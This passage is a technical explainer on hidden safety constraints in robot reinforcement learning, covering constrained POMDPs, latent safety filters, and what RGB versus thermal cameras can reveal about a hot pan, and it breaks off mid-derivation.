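# Partial observability and hidden safety constraints in reinforcement learning: what a camera cannot show about danger

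## What must an agent observe to stay safe?

A machine faces partial observability when its sensors capture only part of what matters for its decisions. For example, a robot arm might have to set one of two identical steel pans on a plastic tray. One pan has just come off a burner and the other has been in a cupboard all day. Only the hot pan would ruin the tray, but both look the same to the arm's single sensor, an ordinary RGB camera, which records visible light as red, green and blue values. If the arm chooses its movements from the current image alone, it will handle both pans the same way, however good its software is.

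*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a laboratory version of the problem, in which a real robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hot plate and must not let the wax overheat. Robot experiments on this question are few and recent, but the theory of decisions under partial observation is much older.

### Rewards and limits

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field as a class of methods for sequential decision making, meaning tasks in which each choice changes the situation that the next choice has to deal with. The learner is the *agent* and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a *state* $s_t$, which comprises everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters for what happens next, including quantities that no sensor reports. The temperature of the pan belongs to the state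 whether or not anybody measures it. The agent picks an *action* $a_t$, such as moving the gripper two centimeters to the left, and the environment passes into a new state. For each step the designer also defines a number, the *reward* $R(s_t,a_t)$: say 1 when the pan reaches the tray and 0 otherwise. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Learning means adjusting the policy, over many attempts, until the sum of rewards is as large as possible on average:

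$$V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible runs under the policy, and $V_\pi$ is the policy's *value function*, the expected total reward from a given starting state.

This formula does not account for safety. Subtracting a penalty whenever something breaks may not prevent breakage, because a policy can still earn more reward overall by breaking things. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a simulated arm to lift a green block from between two red ones, with a penalty for knocking a red one over. The arm still knocked one over in 36 percent of the test runs. Better tuning of the penalty might have helped, as they concede, though it is tedious. Much of the field therefore states safety as a separate *constraint*,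 which the policy has to satisfy regardless of the reward.

Constraints usually take one of two forms. A *cost limit* uses a second number per step, the cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and caps its expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi$$

Here $\xi$ is the limit, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later harm count for less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks this among the most popular formulations and gives the practical reason that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward. The alternative is a *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ of states that the system must never enter, so $s_t\notin\mathcal{F}$ at every step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls constraints that must hold at each time step "instantaneous".

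Rare accidents bring out the difference. Suppose a melted tray costs 1 and the limit is 0.02 per run. A policy that melts one tray in every hundred runs has an expected cost of 0.01 and satisfies the cost limit, although it plainly enters the failure set. (Some formulations are stricter about the total. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes one in which the accumulated cost must stay under the limit in every run, with no averaging.)

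A failure set can be translated into a cost. *FISAR* (2020) assigns a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 otherwise, then adds up the costs over a finite run without discounting. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates such a cost to a probability. For a run of $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each unsafe state and $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ to each safe state, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. The $\frac{\delta}{T+1}$ terms subtract a total of $\delta$ over the run, so without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps must be at most $\delta$. Any run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so the probability of a violation is also at most $\delta$.

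A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A robot that leaves a hot pan on the tray for fifty steps in one of every hundred runs has a violation probability of 1 percent but an expected 0.5 unsafe steps per run. Limiting the expected number is the more demanding requirement, and a designer who uses it to keep the probability of any accident low may end up with a more cautious robot than necessary.

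The cost is a function of the state, and the failure set is a set of states. Neither definition uses the camera image. Whether the tray melts, for example, depends on the temperature of the pan.

### Observations and beliefs

An *observation* $o_t$ is the sensors' output at one moment. Murphy calls the assumption that the observation reveals the state a common simplification. With that assumption, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Without it, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), or a constrained POMDP (CPOMDP) if there is also a cost limit.

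An agent in a POMDP need not react to the latest image alone. It can maintain a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state, given everything it has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule supplies the update. Start from the old belief and work out where the last action would have led from each possible state. Then weight every resulting state by how probable the new observation would be in it, and rescale the numbers so that they add up to one. *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2010) gives the full formula, which in slightly different notation is

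$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\,\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

where $b$ is the old belief and $b'$ the new one. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $O(o\mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ once the system is in $s'$, and the denominator does the rescaling.

For the two pans, suppose the camera is equally likely to produce a given image whether the pan is hot or cold. Then $O$ is the same for both states and cancels out in the rescaling, so even a thousand more such images will not shift the belief toward either state. The prior belief and the transition probabilities $T$ still can. If an earlier frame showed this pan on a lit burner, the belief in "hot" starts out high, and $T$ lowers it gradually as the pan has time to cool. The robot may therefore be able to infer the danger from earlier observations even when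 the current image is uninformative. A safety constraint is *hidden* when the agent cannot determine from its observations whether the constraint is being violated or is about to be.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) points out that the update also requires an initial distribution over states, a transition model and an observation model, and that the agent has to learn these from experience if nobody supplies them. An agent with a camera normally has to learn them, because even a small color image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and no engineer will write down the probability of each such image for each possible state of a kitchen.

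### World models and safety filters

A *world model* is a learned network that fills this role. It compresses observations into an internal state, the *latent state* $z$, and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. Nakamura and colleagues describe a world model with two parts. An encoder computes the current latent state from the newest observation and the latent state predicted a moment earlier. A transition model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Training requires recordings of observations and actions but no measurements of the true state. A common method is to adjust the network until the recorded images can be reconstructed from its latent states. After training, the transition model can run on its own predictions without new observations, and researchers call these simulated futures the model's "imagination".

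The latent state serves roughly as a belief, but Kim and colleagues stress that no one specifies in advance which variables it must track. A classical estimator such as a Kalman filter tracks variables that an engineer has listed. If temperature is on the list, the estimator represents uncertainty about temperature explicitly, even when measurements are poor. A world model is trained to reconstruct and predict observations well, so its latent state may not include temperature at all.

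A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors and substitutes a fallback action when it predicts a violation. The proposals can come from a policy or any other source, including a person with a hand controller. Nakamura and colleagues built a *latent safety filter*, which works on the latent state of a world model, and tried it on a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, under the rule that no candy may fall out. The filter consists of a failure classifier, a value function, a fallback policy and a threshold.

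The *failure classifier* $\ell(z)$ gives each latent state a number, negative if a failure has occurred and positive if not. By itself it is of little use, since it responds to candy that is already on the table. The *value function* looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

with $z'$ the predicted latent state after action $a$. For every available action, the formula takes the value of the state it would lead to and keeps the best. It then compares that with the present margin $\ell(z)$ and keeps the lower of the two. If the predictions are exact, $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the robot will pass through, supposing it does its best from now on, and a negative value means that a failure has happened or is already unavoidable. (In practice the team added a discount factor, which makes the learning problem well behaved.) The value function for rewards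 is a sum, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one. This one is a minimum and allows no such compensation. In one simulated run with the blocks, the classifier registered a failure at step 28, once the red blocks had fallen over, while the value function had marked the situation as lost at step 14, when they began to tip.

The *fallback policy* chooses the action with the highest safety value, and the *threshold* $\epsilon$ determines when it takes over. For each proposed action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If that state's safety value is above $\epsilon$, the robot carries out the proposed action; otherwise it carries out the fallback action. In theory $\epsilon$ should be 0, but on the real arm the team set it to 0.3, following the common practice of leaving a margin for numerical errors and delays. They ran the check 15 times a second. A deliberately poorly trained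 policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the value function and the fallback policy in simulations generated by the world model. This avoided further real spills but made the filter dependent on the model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in a world model can propagate into the safety value function, and Nakamura and colleagues say the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. For that reason, 150 of their 1,300 training recordings show the robot spilling candy.

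All of this depends on the latent state $z$. If $z$ is the same for a hot pan and a cold one, the filter's output is the same too. Kim and colleagues call this a central assumption of latent safe control, that the safety-critical features are observable in the latent state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, state the assumption for the observation itself, which alone must be enough to tell whether the system is in the failure set. This is reasonable for Skittles, because the camera can show a spill on the table even though it cannot show where the candy lies inside the bag. The assumption can fail for a steel pan, because an overheated one can look exactly like a cold one.

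*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) starts from the fact that a filter makes the same decision about a given action in any two states that share a latent state. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter must be wrong about at least one of them. The observation may never have contained the difference between the states, or the encoder may have dropped it. A second encoder reading the same image can recover the difference only if the first one dropped it.

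### Label, input and prediction target

A designer who wants the pan's temperature to influence the robot can bring it in at three places.

The failure classifier learns from *training labels*, which mark each recorded moment as safe or unsafe. For the simulated blocks, Nakamura and colleagues derived the labels from the blocks' tilt in the simulator, which the robot's sensors did not provide. For the candy, they labeled the camera images by hand. Hand labeling doesn't help with a pan, because the person sees the same image as the robot. Kim and colleagues took their wax labels from a thermal infrared camera, which records the radiation that objects emit because they are warm. They labeled a frame as a failure when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeded a fixed value.

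Correctly labeling a danger doesn't ensure that the robot can detect it during operation. If a hot and a cold frame lead to the same latent state, the classifier receives the same input with contradictory labels, and no amount of training will let it fit both. It can matter which part of the system the labels train. Mootz and colleagues compare using them to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder beside it. In their navigation task, the separate encoder led to the fewest refusals of safe actions. It did so by keeping more of the information in the image, but it can't add information that the camera didn't capture.

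The *sensor input* is what the robot receives during operation. An infrared camera on the arm shows how hot this pan is now, which neither a label nor a training exercise from last month can do. But someone has to buy, mount and maintain the camera on every robot.

The *prediction target* is what the world model is trained to reproduce, and it can differ from the input. For example, a model can take in RGB images and be trained to reproduce both those images and the corresponding infrared ones. Where the RGB image shows no trace of heat, the predicted temperature is at best a guess. The model may still learn how actions affect temperature, for instance that lifting a pan off a hot plate lowers the risk of overheating. Training on infrared targets also favors an encoder that keeps faint visual signs of heat, such as a patch of melted wax, that matter little for reproducing the RGB image.

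Kim and colleagues trained three world models for the wax task, and they differ in exactly these respects:

| World model | Source of the safety label | Input on the robot | Images to reproduce in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB only | infrared | RGB | RGB |
| Multimodal | infrared | RGB and infrared | RGB and infrared |
| RGB with multimodal supervision | infrared | RGB | RGB and infrared |

All three models were trained using thermal data, so knowing that a robot "learned from infrared" isn't enough to tell whether it can sense heat now. The design also separates the effect of the prediction target from the effect of the robot's camera. The RGB-only model and the model with multimodal supervision have the same labels and input, so a difference in their behavior suggests that the prediction target is responsible. The model with multimodal supervision and the fully multimodal model differ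 only in the camera on the robot.

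## What do visible-light and thermal cameras show?

A color camera records lamplight or sunlight that bounces off the pan, while a thermal camera records radiation that the pan itself emits.

### Reflected light

Each of the three values in an RGB pixel comes from a different color filter. Leaving aside the angle of the light, the value for filter $c$ is

$$I_c=\int E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,S_c(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

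where $E(\lambda)$ is the strength of the illumination at wavelength $\lambda$, $\rho(\lambda)$ is the fraction of it that the surface reflects toward the camera, and $S_c(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of the sensor behind the filter. Temperature does not appear in the formula. It affects the image only if heat changes $\rho$, as when bread browns, or puts something new in front of the camera, such as steam. In the wax experiment, overheated wax had often visibly melted in places, as Kim and colleagues report.

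Such side effects are an unreliable guide to temperature. A dry steel pan at 150 °C shows none, and toast stays brown after it has gone cold. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick either the hot or the cold bottle from an identical pair, one filled with water at about 60 °C and the other with water at about 20 °C. The bottles gave no visual clue to their temperature. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, can't distinguish them either, because they have the same shape.

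Objects glow visibly when they get hot enough. In *Incandescence*, Russell and Harrison put the minimum at about 390 °C for a dark-adapted eye, and the glow at that temperature has no color. The familiar dull red appears in a lighted room at about 500 °C. A camera's threshold may differ somewhat, since it depends on exposure time and filters. A frying pan at 200 °C is far below both figures, so in most cooking an RGB camera can show heat only through its side effects.

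### Emitted radiation

That frying pan does radiate, but almost entirely at wavelengths an RGB camera cannot record. Physicists start from an idealized object, the *black body*, which absorbs all radiation that strikes it and emits as much as any object can by virtue of its temperature. Its radiation spreads over a wide range of wavelengths. Wien's displacement law gives the wavelength at which the curve is highest:

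$$\lambda_{\text{peak}}=\frac{b}{T},\qquad b\approx 2898\ \mu\text{m}\cdot\text{K}$$

$T$ is the temperature in kelvins, the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. At the wax's limit of 72 °C, $T$ is 345.15 K and the peak is at $2898/345.15\approx 8.4$ micrometers. Visible light ends at about 0.7 micrometers, a twelfth of that.

A black body's radiation spreads widely around its peak wavelength. At 72 °C, a quarter of the energy lies below 8.4 micrometers and another quarter between 8.4 and 11.9. Kim and colleagues mounted a FLIR Lepton, a thermal camera module that weighs about a gram, on the robot's wrist. According to Teledyne FLIR's *Lepton Series* (2025), the module records wavelengths from 8 to 14 micrometers, which covers a good part of this radiation. Above about 89 °C the peak falls below 8 micrometers, outside this band, but the camera still works because a hotter black body emits more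 at every wavelength. Teledyne FLIR gives an upper limit of 140 °C in the more sensitive setting and 400 or 450 °C, depending on the model, in the less sensitive one.

According to FLIR's *Lepton Engineering Datasheet*, the module's lens focuses the radiation onto a grid of *microbolometers*, tiny elements of vanadium oxide. The radiation warms each element slightly, which changes its electrical resistance, and the electronics measure the change. The larger models have 160 by 120 elements and deliver 8.7 new images per second, so the picture is coarser and updates more slowly than a typical color camera's.

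Only some infrared cameras are thermal cameras. Many depth and night-vision cameras use infrared light just beyond visible red, which comes from their own small lamp or projector. They record the light that objects reflect, so a hot pan and a cold one look as similar in their images as in an RGB camera's.

### From radiation to temperature

A thermal camera measures radiation and has to infer the temperature. The main difficulty is that real surfaces emit less than a black body does. The fraction they do emit is the *emissivity* $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. By Kirchhoff's law, a surface absorbs the same fraction of radiation at a given wavelength as it emits. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, so a pan with low emissivity mostly mirrors the warmth of the room. Roughly, the camera receives a signal

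$$S\propto \varepsilon\,T^4+(1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{room}}^4$$

The fourth powers come from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the total radiation at all wavelengths. They are approximate for a camera that covers only 8 to 14 micrometers, but accurate enough to show the size of the problem.

Suppose two pans are at 72 °C in a room at 22 °C, one dull and black with $\varepsilon=0.95$ and the other polished with $\varepsilon=0.1$. A thermal camera that treats both as black bodies would show the dull pan at 70 °C and the polished one at 28 °C, so the polished pan would appear lukewarm.

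Software can solve the equation for $T$ given the emissivity and the temperature of the surroundings, and FLIR provides settings for both. But when emissivity is low, small errors in the settings cause large errors in the result. If the room around the polished pan is at 27 °C but the setting is 22 °C, the corrected reading for a pan at 72 °C is about 98 °C. The Lepton also applies a single value of each setting to the whole scene, whereas a kitchen has steel, plastic and wax side by side. A patch of matte black paint on the pan would probably improve the reading more than a better camera would.

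Even with the right settings, small thermal cameras are not very accurate. Teledyne FLIR gives a typical error of ±5 °C or 5 percent, whichever is greater, in the more sensitive setting, and twice that in the other. FLIR's more detailed figures apply to a small black body 25 centimeters from the lens, with everything at a steady temperature. In surroundings at 30 °C, the typical error is ±7 °C for a target at 10 °C and ±5 °C for targets at 50 and 100 °C. Calibrating the individual camera against two reference black bodies brings the error down to ±3 °C at 50 °C and ±4 °C at 100 °C. Another manufacturer's sales sheet, Topdon's *TC001 Max*, promises ±2 °C or 2 percent. (Yu and colleagues used a TC001, a different model from the same company.)

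A robot arm is a worse place for a thermal camera than a test bench. FLIR warns that heat from nearby motors and electronics can add to the radiation reaching the sensor, and that the camera's corrections cannot compensate for a heat source that varies. The motors of a working arm are such a source, because they constantly warm up and cool down.

The same cameras are much better at detecting temperature differences than at measuring absolute temperature. The Lepton's sensitivity, the smallest difference that stands out from the noise, is below 0.05 °C, a hundredth of its typical error. It can clearly show that one pan is warmer than another even when both readings are off by several degrees.

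In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues' camera images covered 57 to 77 °C, and their brightness limit, at 0.75 of that range, corresponds to 72 °C. If the camera was off by up to 5 °C, the true temperature at the limit was between 67 and 77 °C. A constant error would hardly affect the comparison between robots, because the same camera provided the labels for all of them, but it would matter to anyone who needed the wax to stay below 72 °C.

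### Drift and automatic contrast

But the error changes over time because the sensor's elements drift, even while the camera is off. The Lepton compensates by recalibrating itself. By default, models with a built-in shutter do this at start-up, then every three minutes or whenever the camera's temperature has changed by more than 1.5 °C. The shutter closes, gives the sensor a uniform surface to measure, and opens again.

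The procedure takes just under a second, and FLIR says the temperature readings are invalid during that time. A safety filter that runs 15 times a second, like the one for the bag of candy, would make about 13 checks without a valid temperature. The camera signals the interruption about two seconds ahead, so a robot programmed to respond to the signal would have time to move a pan off the heat first.

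Automatic contrast is a subtler problem because it can make the same shade stand for different temperatures in different images. The Lepton's raw image distinguishes 16,384 levels, far more than a normal display can use, so the camera can compress them to 256 shades of gray. The algorithm gives more shades to the levels that occupy more pixels. As a result, a pan at 90 °C in one scene may look as bright as a pan at 50 °C in another. Adding artificial colors doesn't restore the temperature information lost in compression.

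A designer can switch the compression off and record temperatures. On the finer of the Lepton's two temperature scales, a pixel value of 30,000 means 300.00 K, or 26.85 °C. Yu and colleagues instead gave their robot the thermal camera's artificially colored image, without extensive calibration, and treated it as a relative signal. That works for an instruction to pick the hot bottle, since the robot can compare the two bottles in a single image, but it would be a poor basis for a rule with a fixed limit in degrees.

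### What a thermal camera misses

Polished metal can look hotter or colder than it is in a thermal image, because it reflects infrared radiation from its surroundings. A steel tray, for example, may look hot because it reflects a hot motor above it.

Window glass behaves quite differently. It lets visible light through but blocks most long-wave infrared, so a thermal camera aimed at an oven door measures the door and not the roast. Yu and colleagues turned the same property to advantage. They placed a box in front of a mirror, so that the color image contained two boxes and the thermal image only one. An ordinary mirror has its silver behind a layer of glass, which stops the box's thermal radiation before it can reach the silver, and the mirror itself stays near room temperature. (A mirror with bare metal on its front would reflect the radiation, as the steel tray does.)

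An object also disappears from a thermal image when it gives off as much radiation as its background, an effect called *thermal crossover*. This is mostly harmless when a robot is checking whether something is too hot to set on a plastic tray, because an object that matches a cool background is usually cool itself, unless it is polished metal. It matters more when a robot uses the thermal image to find things. Yu and colleagues note that their cold bottle was hard to locate in dim light because its temperature was close to that of the room.

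Finally, a thermal camera measures surface temperature. In another of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to dig up a chicken wing at about 50 °C from under half a centimeter of cat litter. The camera could not image the wing, but heat had spread up through the litter and left a warm patch on top. But the wall of a good vacuum flask lets so little heat through that a flask of boiling water can look as cool as an empty one. Even where heat does get through, it takes time, so the surface temperature lags behind the temperature inside.

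### Which sensor for which danger?

Even an exact surface temperature is not enough to tell whether an object is safe to touch. The 72 °C limit in the experiment applied to wax. Skin has no single limit, because a burn also depends on how long the contact lasts and how quickly the material transfers heat. A baker can reach briefly into an oven full of air at 200 °C but must not touch the metal rack, which is no hotter. Applying a rule against handing people things that burn them therefore requires knowing the material and the likely contact time, which a thermal camera does not measure, as well as the temperature.

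Heat is also only one of many dangers. The comparison below includes a touch sensor of the kind Kim and colleagues used for their pouring task. It is a soft gel pad on the robot's finger, with a small camera behind it that records how the pad deforms. "Directly" means the sensor responds to the dangerous property itself, and "side effects" means it responds to something that often accompanies that property. The two sets of robot experiments support the entries on hot surfaces and bottles. Most of the others follow from what each sensor measures, and a particular product may do better or worse.

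| Danger | RGB | Depth | Thermal | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot surface | Side effects: melting, steam, browning; a glow from about 500 °C | Not at all | Directly, but unreliable on shiny metal | Not at all with a gel pad; directly with a thermometer in the fingertip |
| Full opaque bottle | Side effects: a spill, once it has happened | Side effects: a large spill | Side effects: contents warmer or colder than the room | Side effects: the weight, once the robot lifts the bottle |
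| Slippery object | Side effects: a wet shine | Not at all | Side effects: a wet surface cools as it dries | Directly, when the object starts to slide |
| Fragile object | Side effects: it looks like glass or eggshell | Side effects: a thin stem or rim | Not at all | Side effects: it gives way under pressure, though glass may break first |
| Live wire | Side effects: damaged insulation, a lit indicator lamp | Not at all | Side effects: warmth, if enough current flows | Not at all |
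| Transparent obstacle | Side effects: reflections, edges, smudges | Often not at all: it may measure the wall behind | Directly, if the temperature differs from the background | Directly, on contact |

Unlike cameras, touch sensors work only when the robot is already in contact with the object. That is acceptable for weighing a bottle in the gripper, but a robot moving at full speed would detect a glass door only by hitting it. The wire is the hardest case because it can be live without carrying any current, and it then stays at room temperature and looks and feels like a dead one. The robot could not distinguish the two with a thermal camera and a gel pad, but it could with a simple voltage detector.

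Whether danger is observable depends on both the sensor and the constraint, so rewording the constraint can be enough to change it. With the same Lepton camera and the same two dull pans, "set down the cooler one" is easy to obey because it requires only a comparison. "Never let a pan exceed 72 °C" is harder because, with an error of 5 °C, the camera cannot distinguish 70 °C from 74 °C.

The designer can deal with this by choosing a rule that the robot can check with the camera, such as taking the pan off the heat at a reading of 67 °C. As long as the error stays within 5 °C (FLIR calls this typical, which is not a guarantee), the pan will not exceed 72 °C. On some days, though, the robot will take it off at a true temperature of 62 °C.

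## When is a safety constraint hidden, and what does that cost?

If a robot takes a pan off the heat at a reading of 67 °C, it gets less cooking done but overheats fewer pans. The best tradeoff it can achieve depends on what its sensors detect, and the constrained POMDP (CPOMDP) makes it possible to calculate that tradeoff.

### The constrained POMDP

Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, define a CPOMDP by ten components. Here they are for a robot that has to decide whether to grasp a pan that may be hot:

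| Component | Meaning | For the pan |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Possible states | Hot, cold |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | Possible actions | Grasp, leave alone |
| $\Omega$ | Possible observations | Camera images |
| $T(s'\mid s,a)$ | Probability of each next state | How likely a hot pan is to have cooled by the next step |
| $O(o\mid s)$ | Probability of each observation | How likely each image is for a hot pan and for a cold one |
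| $R(s,a)$ | Reward | 1 for any grasp |
| $c(s,a)$ | Cost | 1 for grasping a hot pan |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor | No effect if there is only one decision |
| $\xi$ | Limit on the expected total cost | 0.05 |
| $b_0$ | Probability of each initial state | Hot with probability 0.2 |

(Some definitions let the observation depend on the last action as well, which is useful for a robot that can touch things.)

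By time $t$ the robot has a *history* $h_t=(o_0,a_0,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$, the list of everything it has observed and done. A policy $\pi(a\mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each action after each possible history, and the task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\xi$$

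The problem is that the cost depends on the state $s_t$, while the policy depends only on the history $h_t$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) states the problem the same way for an agent whose observations are images.

The history doesn't include the costs. Kim, Lee and colleagues point out in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that a policy in the standard model does not react to the costs it has incurred or the rewards it has received. If the robot can smell a melting tray and should respond to the smell, the designer has to add the smell to the observations.

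In *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) gave an early, seven-component definition of constrained POMDPs and an exact method for solving small ones. They trace the problem to Altman's 1999 book on constrained decision processes in which the agent sees the state, and to Shiryaev's 1963 work on change detection, where someone watching a noisy signal must raise the alarm soon after the signal changes but rarely before. One of their examples has a hidden safety constraint. Metal fatigue weakens bridges and airframes, and inspections reveal the damage only imperfectly. The maintainer wants to spend as little as possible while keeping the probability of a collapse at about one in a million.

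### Aliased states

States that produce the same observation are *aliased*. Suppose a hot pan and a cold pan produce the same image $o$, and a robot's policy reads only the current image. The robot then grasps either pan with the same probability, $p=\pi(\text{grasp}\mid o)$. It wrongly grasps the hot pan with probability $p$ and wrongly leaves the cold pan alone with probability $1-p$. These error probabilities add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other. A policy that never randomizes has $p=0$ or $p=1$, so it is always wrong about one of the pans.

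Most sensors are noisy rather than blind, and the argument extends to them. Let $g_{\text{hot}}$ and $g_{\text{cold}}$ be the probabilities that the robot grasps a hot pan and a cold one. Then

$$g_{\text{hot}}+(1-g_{\text{cold}})\ \ge\ 1-D$$

where $D$ is the *total variation distance* between the observations from hot pans and those from cold pans. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. If the observations are equally probable in both states, $D=0$ and the errors add up to at least 1, as before. Now take a thermal sensor that reads "hot" for 90 percent of hot pans and 5 percent of cold ones. For this sensor $D=0.85$, so the errors add up to at least 0.15. A robot that grasps whenever the sensor reads "cold" achieves exactly that, with 10 percent of hot pans missed and 5 percent of cold pans refused.

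A robot with a memory can do better than this if its earlier observations differ. Let $\theta$ stand for "hot at the start" or "cold at the start". The probability of a whole history is

$$\Pr(h_t\mid\theta)=\Pr(o_0\mid\theta)\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\Pr(o_{k+1}\mid h_k,a_k,\theta)$$

The factors $\pi(a_k\mid h_k)$ describe the robot's choices and do not contain $\theta$. If the remaining factors are also the same for hot and cold pans, every history is equally probable in both cases, so the robot will grasp hot pans exactly as often as cold ones at every step, no matter how much it remembers. To treat the pans differently, it needs at least one observation whose probability depends on $\theta$, such as an early frame that shows a lit burner. When two runs produce the same history, the proof for a single image applies with $h_t$ in place of $o$.

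A safety constraint is hidden after a given history if the agent's belief still gives some probability to two states, and an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. By this definition, most real-world constraints are hidden, because very few sensors reduce a probability to exactly zero. In practice, the important quantity is the remaining probability that the action is unsafe.

### Sensor loss and encoder loss

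Let $g(s)$ be the observation the sensor produces in state $s$, and let $z=E(g(s))$ be the latent state the encoder $E$ computes from it. Either the sensor or the encoder can lose the difference between a hot pan and a cold one.

Mootz and colleagues give a one-line proof that a second encoder can recover only the differences that the first one dropped. If $g(s)=g(s')$, then $E(g(s))=E(g(s'))$ for every encoder $E$, because $E$ receives the same input both times. But two different images may share a latent state under one encoder and not under another.

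In their navigation task, only the encoder hides the constraint. A planner pushes a ball toward a goal in a simulated maze, where a randomly placed block stands in the way. The block appears in the camera images but not in the other inputs, which are the ball's position and speed. The team generated 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which was chosen so that the same proposed push would cause a collision in one and be safe in the other.

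The world model's encoder had dropped the block almost completely. The latent states of the two scenes in a pair typically lay about a hundred thousand times closer together than those of scenes from different pairs. A safety filter trained on these latent states refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. That makes exactly one mistake per pair, as the aliasing argument predicts. (The latent states were not perfectly identical, so a more sensitive classifier might in principle have picked up the difference, but the trained one did not.)

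The team then trained a separate encoder on the safety labels, using the same images. Its filter got both scenes right in 86 percent of the pairs, so the images must have contained the information the filter needed. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped much less, and that filter got both scenes right in only 10 percent of the pairs.

Encoder loss calls for more training or a different training objective, whereas sensor loss calls for new hardware or a new source of evidence.

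Forgetting is also a kind of encoder loss. If an early frame showed the pan on a lit burner but the latent state no longer reflects this a minute later, the encoder has lost evidence that the robot received.

### The price of not seeing the heat

Suppose the robot meets one pan per run and decides once whether to grasp it. As in the table of components, the pan is hot with probability 0.2, every grasp earns a reward of 1, grasping a hot pan incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 0.05.

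With only an RGB camera, the robot can't tell which pans are hot, so it can only choose how often to grasp. If it grasps with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p$ and the expected cost is $0.2p$. The cost limit therefore caps $p$, and so the expected reward, at 0.25. Out of 100 pans, the robot grasps 25 on average, 5 of them hot.

It may seem odd that the best policy leaves the decision to chance, but a policy without randomness could only grasp every pan, at a cost of 0.2, or none. Kim, Lee and colleagues show that this can happen in CPOMDPs generally. In their counterexample the agent always receives the same observation. It can earn a reward of 1 by acting immediately, at a cost of 1, but the limit is only 0.95. An agent that may not randomize has to wait one step, until the discount factor of 0.9 has reduced the cost to 0.9. By then the opportunity may have passed, and the expected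 discounted reward is only 0.81. An agent that acts immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never, earns 0.95. (The example also shows an odd property of discounting, which is that an agent can bring its cost under the limit by doing the same harm later.)

A penalty cannot produce this policy reliably. If the designer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ for each hot pan, a grasp is worth $1-0.2\lambda$ on average. The robot then does best by grasping every pan if $\lambda$ is below 5 and none if $\lambda$ is above 5. At exactly 5, the average total is the same however often the robot grasps. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, note more generally that penalties can lead to policies that are too cautious or too risky, depending on the numbers chosen.

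With a perfect thermal sensor, the robot can grasp all the cold pans and none of the hot ones, for a reward of 0.80 and a cost of zero. If the designer only cares about the average limit, the robot can also grasp a quarter of the hot pans, which uses up the budget of 0.05 and raises the reward to 0.85.

The imperfect sensor, which detects 90 percent of hot pans and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of cold ones, comes surprisingly close. Out of 100 pans, it reads "cold" for 78, of which 76 are cold and 2 are hot. A robot that grasps only these 78 gets a reward of 0.78 and a cost of 0.02, which leaves 0.03 of the budget. The other 22 pans read "hot", and 18 of them are. By grasping one in six of these 22, the robot uses the remaining 0.03 and raises its reward to about 0.82.

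So at the same limit, the hidden temperature costs the robot 0.60 in reward compared with a perfect sensor, and most of that loss disappears with a mediocre one. The figure depends on how common hot pans are. If $q$ is the share of hot pans, the best reward is

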